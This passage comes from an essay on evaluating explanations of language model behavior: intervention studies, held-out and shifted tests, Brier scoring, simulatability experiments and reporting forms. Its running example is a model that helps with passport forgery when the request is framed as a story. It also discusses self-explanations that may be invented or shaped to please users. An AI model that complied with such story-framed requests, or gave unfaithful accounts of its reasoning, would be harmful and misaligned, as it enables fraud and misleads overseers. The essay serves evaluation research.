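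However, the heads that predicted the nesting rule didn't always cause it. The researchers made every head give equal weight to all earlier tokens and measured accuracy on the new strings. Accuracy fell in models with one type of head, as expected if the head helped to apply the rule. It rose in models with another type, so those heads had been hindering the rule they predicted. This second type was much more common on familiar strings. A forecaster could therefore use such a head to predict correctly while being wrong about what it does, as long as the new model came from a similar population. Developers of a large language model rarely have hundreds of comparable models to find such a link.

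The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may compensate for the damage on familiar inputs but fail on new ones. So even an experimentally tested claim about a mechanism may hold only for the kind of input in the experiment.

Some one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using that rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples there wrong. Li's team suspects that the behavior comes from a circuit left over from early in training, which later training suppressed only for familiar inputs. A researcher could correctly explain how such a model handles every familiar string and still leave out the part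 that determines its answers to the new ones.

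## How should these explanations be evaluated?

How much a successful explanation is worth depends on the cases it succeeded on.

### Four tests, from lenient to strict

Suppose developers think their model helps with forging a passport only when the request comes inside a story. The easiest test is whether this explanation fits the cases they already know. But they can adjust it until it fits, and many rival explanations may fit too. For one tiny XOR network, roughly 45,500 did. An explanation that passes this test could still be right, but passing isn't enough to justify a forecast.

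A stricter test uses held-out cases, which come from the same source but that nobody looked at while forming the explanation. Success supports forecasts about further requests from that source, but it doesn't show that the stories cause the model to help. Requests with stories are also longer, so "the model helps when the request is long" might predict the results just as well.

To separate the effect of a story from the effect of length, the developers can put some plain requests inside stories and lengthen others with irrelevant text. If the stories make the model more likely to help and the extra text does not, the developers can predict how adding or removing a story will change the model's behavior on the kinds of request they tested.

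In the strictest test, developers choose a condition they haven't tried, such as requests in Portuguese, write down what the explanation implies the model will do, and only then run the model. The order matters because an explanation will hold under some new conditions by luck, and anyone who selects those conditions afterwards is only fitting known cases. Passing the test supports relying on the explanation in Portuguese and gives some reason to expect it to hold in similar languages. It is little evidence that the explanation will hold after a different kind of change, such as further training.

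Some purposes don't require the strictest test. For example, held-out cases are enough to estimate how many failures to expect from the same customers next week.

### What to compare the score with

If the model refuses 90% of forgery requests, someone who predicts a refusal every time will be right 90% of the time. So 90% accuracy is no evidence that an explanation helps predict the model's responses to these requests.

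The Brier score allows a better comparison. It is the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability of a refusal and o is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 0.9 can expect a score of

0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

Now suppose a quarter of the requests come inside stories, and the model refuses 60% of those and all the others. A forecaster who has learned these rates from earlier requests says 0.6 for a request inside a story and 1 for any other. Her expected score is

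0.25 × [0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)²] + 0.75 × 0 = 0.06.

The explanation has removed a third of the error, but her accuracy is still 90%. Even requests inside stories are more likely to be refused than not, so if she had to answer yes or no, she would predict a refusal every time.

She also needs enough test requests. With 100, chance typically moves the difference between the two scores by about 0.015, which is half of the gain. With 1,000, it moves the difference by about 0.005.

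The explanation also helps if the mixture of requests changes. If half of next month's requests come inside stories and nothing else changes, she can forecast that the refusal rate will fall to 80% before seeing any answers. Her expected score will be 0.12, compared with 0.17 for someone who keeps forecasting 0.9.

### Simulatability experiments

Simulatability is the degree to which someone who has been given an explanation can predict what the system will do on new inputs. A typical experiment has five steps:

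1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenters choose related questions, which they call counterfactuals.
3. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts the model's answer to the new question.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation.
5. The experimenters put the new questions to the model and score both sets of predictions.

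Predictions made without the explanation are the control. If they are already accurate, a high score with the explanation may mean only that the answers were easy to guess.

Some earlier experiments asked people to predict the model's answer to the same question it had explained, and the explanation often gave that answer away. For example, "monkeys live about 20 years and people about 80" practically answers whether a monkey would outlive a person. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, avoided this by asking people to predict answers to new questions. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslims and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one.

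In an experiment with yes-or-no questions, people could infer an answer from the explanation for about 59% of the new questions, even though another model had written these questions to suit the explanation. About 80% of the inferences were right. The experiment had no control without explanations, so it is hard to say how much the explanations contributed. The explanations clearly contained some information, because the share of correct inferences fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the models defend answers they had rejected.

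Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Different people's ratings agreed moderately well (0.388), but the ratings had almost no correlation with correct predictions (0.012). Training a model to give explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

### Do models' explanations of themselves help?

The largest recent experiment found that models' explanations of their own answers help predict how they will answer similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no judgement about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The two questions in each pair came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features, such as the patient's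 age and cholesterol. Five other language models predicted the tested models' answers to the second question.

The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors. Across the 18 models, explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors and raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The share of errors removed also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

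Any sensible explanation might help, whoever wrote it, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 30% and 36%, beating the replacements in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves, though the replacements still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

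A forecaster who only wants to predict ordinary cases may not care where an explanation's benefit comes from. But an outsider's explanation presumably helps because it describes how a sensible model would approach the question, so it is least likely to help when the model does something odd. Those are often the cases a forecaster most wants to predict.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

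### Predictions by people

People seem to gain less from these explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, a difference of about 15 correct predictions in 700 that might be due to chance. Participants' average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

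When language models made the predictions in the same study, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions agreed with theirs only about 60% of the time. An experiment with model predictors is therefore weak evidence about how an explanation will affect a human reader's predictions.

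Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion that they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant dropped a correct prediction and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Explanations also helped little when the new question changed an assumption of the original one, such as by supposing that a country had a president instead of a king. Participants answered these questions correctly 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it, both worse than a coin toss. These questions were the closest the study came to testing a shift in conditions.

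### Leaked answers and unfaithful explanations

Using new questions doesn't completely prevent leakage. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions, where both questions in a pair were about the same passage of text. GPT-5 mini tried to predict the exact answers of three small open models:

| What the predictor received | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
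|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation that the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution results that another model had rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The word with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The step-by-step reasoning looks far better than the rest, whereas the two earlier studies of yes-or-no questions found no clear difference between reasoning before an answer and explaining it afterwards. Leakage may be part of the reason. In one example, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning given to the predictor already included a statement that the passage didn't mention such an office. The predictor could easily guess that the model would decline to answer.

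Hong and Roth checked how much of the benefit of a model's reasoning was specific to that model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage or the task that helped with any of the models. Experimenters can include this comparison as a second control, alongside predictions made without an explanation.

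Another objection is that an explanation can be plausible, and even useful, without describing what caused the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from introspection, and that they may be invented or shaped to please the user. Prediction doesn't require a true account of the cause. For example, the attention heads that predicted the nesting rule also hindered it. But an explanation that works only because it correlates with the real cause will fail when that correlation breaks. Held-out cases from the same source usually won't reveal this weakness, but testing under a shift stated in advance might.

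Randomness also complicates scoring. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model's answers and explanations can both vary between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Even a perfect explanation can't perfectly predict a model whose answers vary. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to calculate the best score any predictor could get on their measure. It was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' explanations had scored about 35%, so randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

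*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) suggests that a useful explanation narrows the possible outputs when the output is a long text, since nobody can expect to predict the exact words. For example, if a model's explanation is that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the Paris Olympics opening ceremony will mention the ceremony. Chen and colleagues proposed scoring this by having the predictor try to pick the model's real output from a set that includes fakes.

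In all these experiments, the models had no obvious reason to hide how they reached their answers. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to models that have such a reason, and they warn that an average gain is not enough assurance where a single failure could be disastrous.

### Exceptions

Any explanation of this kind will eventually have an exception, and its defenders will be tempted to blame interference from some other factor. Under Pietroski and Rey's condition, that defense should count only if there is independent evidence that the factor interferes.

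An experiment can provide evidence of interference in a language model. Suppose developers claim that a model refuses forgery requests that contain no story, but it helps with 6 out of 500, and 5 of those 6 contain a table. The developers add a table to each of 100 plain requests that the model refused, and it now helps with 30. When they add the same information in ordinary sentences instead, it helps with only one. This shows that tables interfere with refusal, so the developers can restrict their claim to requests without tables. The sixth exception still counts as a failure, as all six would have if the tables had made no difference.

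Restricting a claim creates a new claim. *The epistemology of hedged laws* (Kowalenko 2011) argues that a ceteris-paribus clause in empirical research gets its content from the factors researchers controlled for. One study found that women who ate nuts almost daily had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who rarely or never did. "Other things equal" here means that age, body mass index, smoking, high blood pressure and the other variables in the study's statistical model stay the same, or within a set range. Adding a variable to the model changes what the clause means. A case counts as an exception only if the listed conditions hold.

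A precise ceteris-paribus clause makes the claim testable, but a factor it doesn't list may still cause the next exception.

If the restricted claim is treated as new, the five requests with tables still count against the original claim. The developers also need new cases to test the restricted claim, because they chose it to fit the old ones.

Each exception should narrow the stated range, but the claim then covers fewer of the cases that people care about. Kowalenko's example that sea turtles have long lives, other things equal, is an extreme case, because predators eat nearly a third of green turtle hatchlings within an hour. "Nothing eats it" is a reasonable condition in a claim about how long turtles can live, but a forecast for a particular hatchling has to allow for predators. Developers should therefore report what share of real cases satisfies their ceteris-paribus clause, as well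 as how well the explanation does on those cases. Otherwise they could keep improving its score by excluding whatever it gets wrong.

### Consistency between explanations

Evaluators often can't check an explanation against the truth, because nobody knows what really happens inside the network. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) calls this the ground-truth problem and proposes two consistency requirements instead.

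The requirement that comes first applies to a single method of explanation. Let z stand for an input together with the model's output, and X(z) for the explanation that the method gives. With d′ as a measure of the distance between cases and d as a measure of the distance between explanations, the method has to satisfy

d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ d(X(z₁), X(z₂)) > δ′

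for limits that depend on the context. In other words, similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions to the second condition, since two different cases can sometimes have the same explanation. They apply the same idea to whole models.

Once several methods have passed, evaluators compare them. An explanation is robust if methods with the same goal agree on it and differ where they should.

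Popular methods have failed these requirements. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced its classification. In one study, most kinds of map looked very similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random parameters. In another, adding a constant to every input changed several kinds of map even though the network's predictions stayed the same. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, rarely agreed with SHAP in some studies.

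Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and they haven't yet tested how strongly the two are correlated. Methods that agree can share a mistake. For example, the theorem on feature attributions covers both SHAP and integrated gradients, so agreement between their scores would not show what happens when an input changes. The requirements are most useful for ruling methods out before anyone spends time on predictive tests.

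### Reporting an explanation

Nguyen makes predictability one of three requirements for scientific understanding of AI, along with reproducibility and explainability. The field is weak on predictability, because most of its successful results come from running experiments and describing what happens, and few come from confirming a prediction made beforehand. There are exceptions, such as when researchers used mathematical theories of extremely wide networks to predict how the best learning rate should change with a model's size.

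Nguyen also notes that there is no generally reliable way to tell when an input lies outside a model's training distribution. Testers should therefore describe a planned shift concretely, as "requests in Portuguese" rather than "out-of-distribution requests".

A short form would make explanations easier to check. The developers fill in everything except the result before the test, and start a new form if they revise the claim. Here is an invented example for the explanation about stories:

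| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model helps with forging a passport only when the request comes inside a story. |
| Clause | The version of the model and the company's instructions stay the same. The request is the first message of a conversation and contains no table. About 85% of real forgery requests meet these conditions. |
| Range tested | 2,000 customer requests in English, and 200 more that the developers rewrote with and without a story. |
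| Forecast | The model will refuse 60% of requests inside stories and all others, in English and also in Portuguese, which is untested. |
| Result | On 1,000 new English requests, the Brier score was 0.06, compared with 0.09 for a constant forecast of 0.9. On 400 Portuguese requests, it was 0.215, compared with 0.230. |

In Portuguese, the model refused 50 of the 100 requests inside stories and 240 of the 300 outside them. The explanation removed a third of the error in English but only about 7% in Portuguese, where the model helped with 60 requests outside stories. The developers should restrict the claim to English and start a new form for whatever they think explains those 60.
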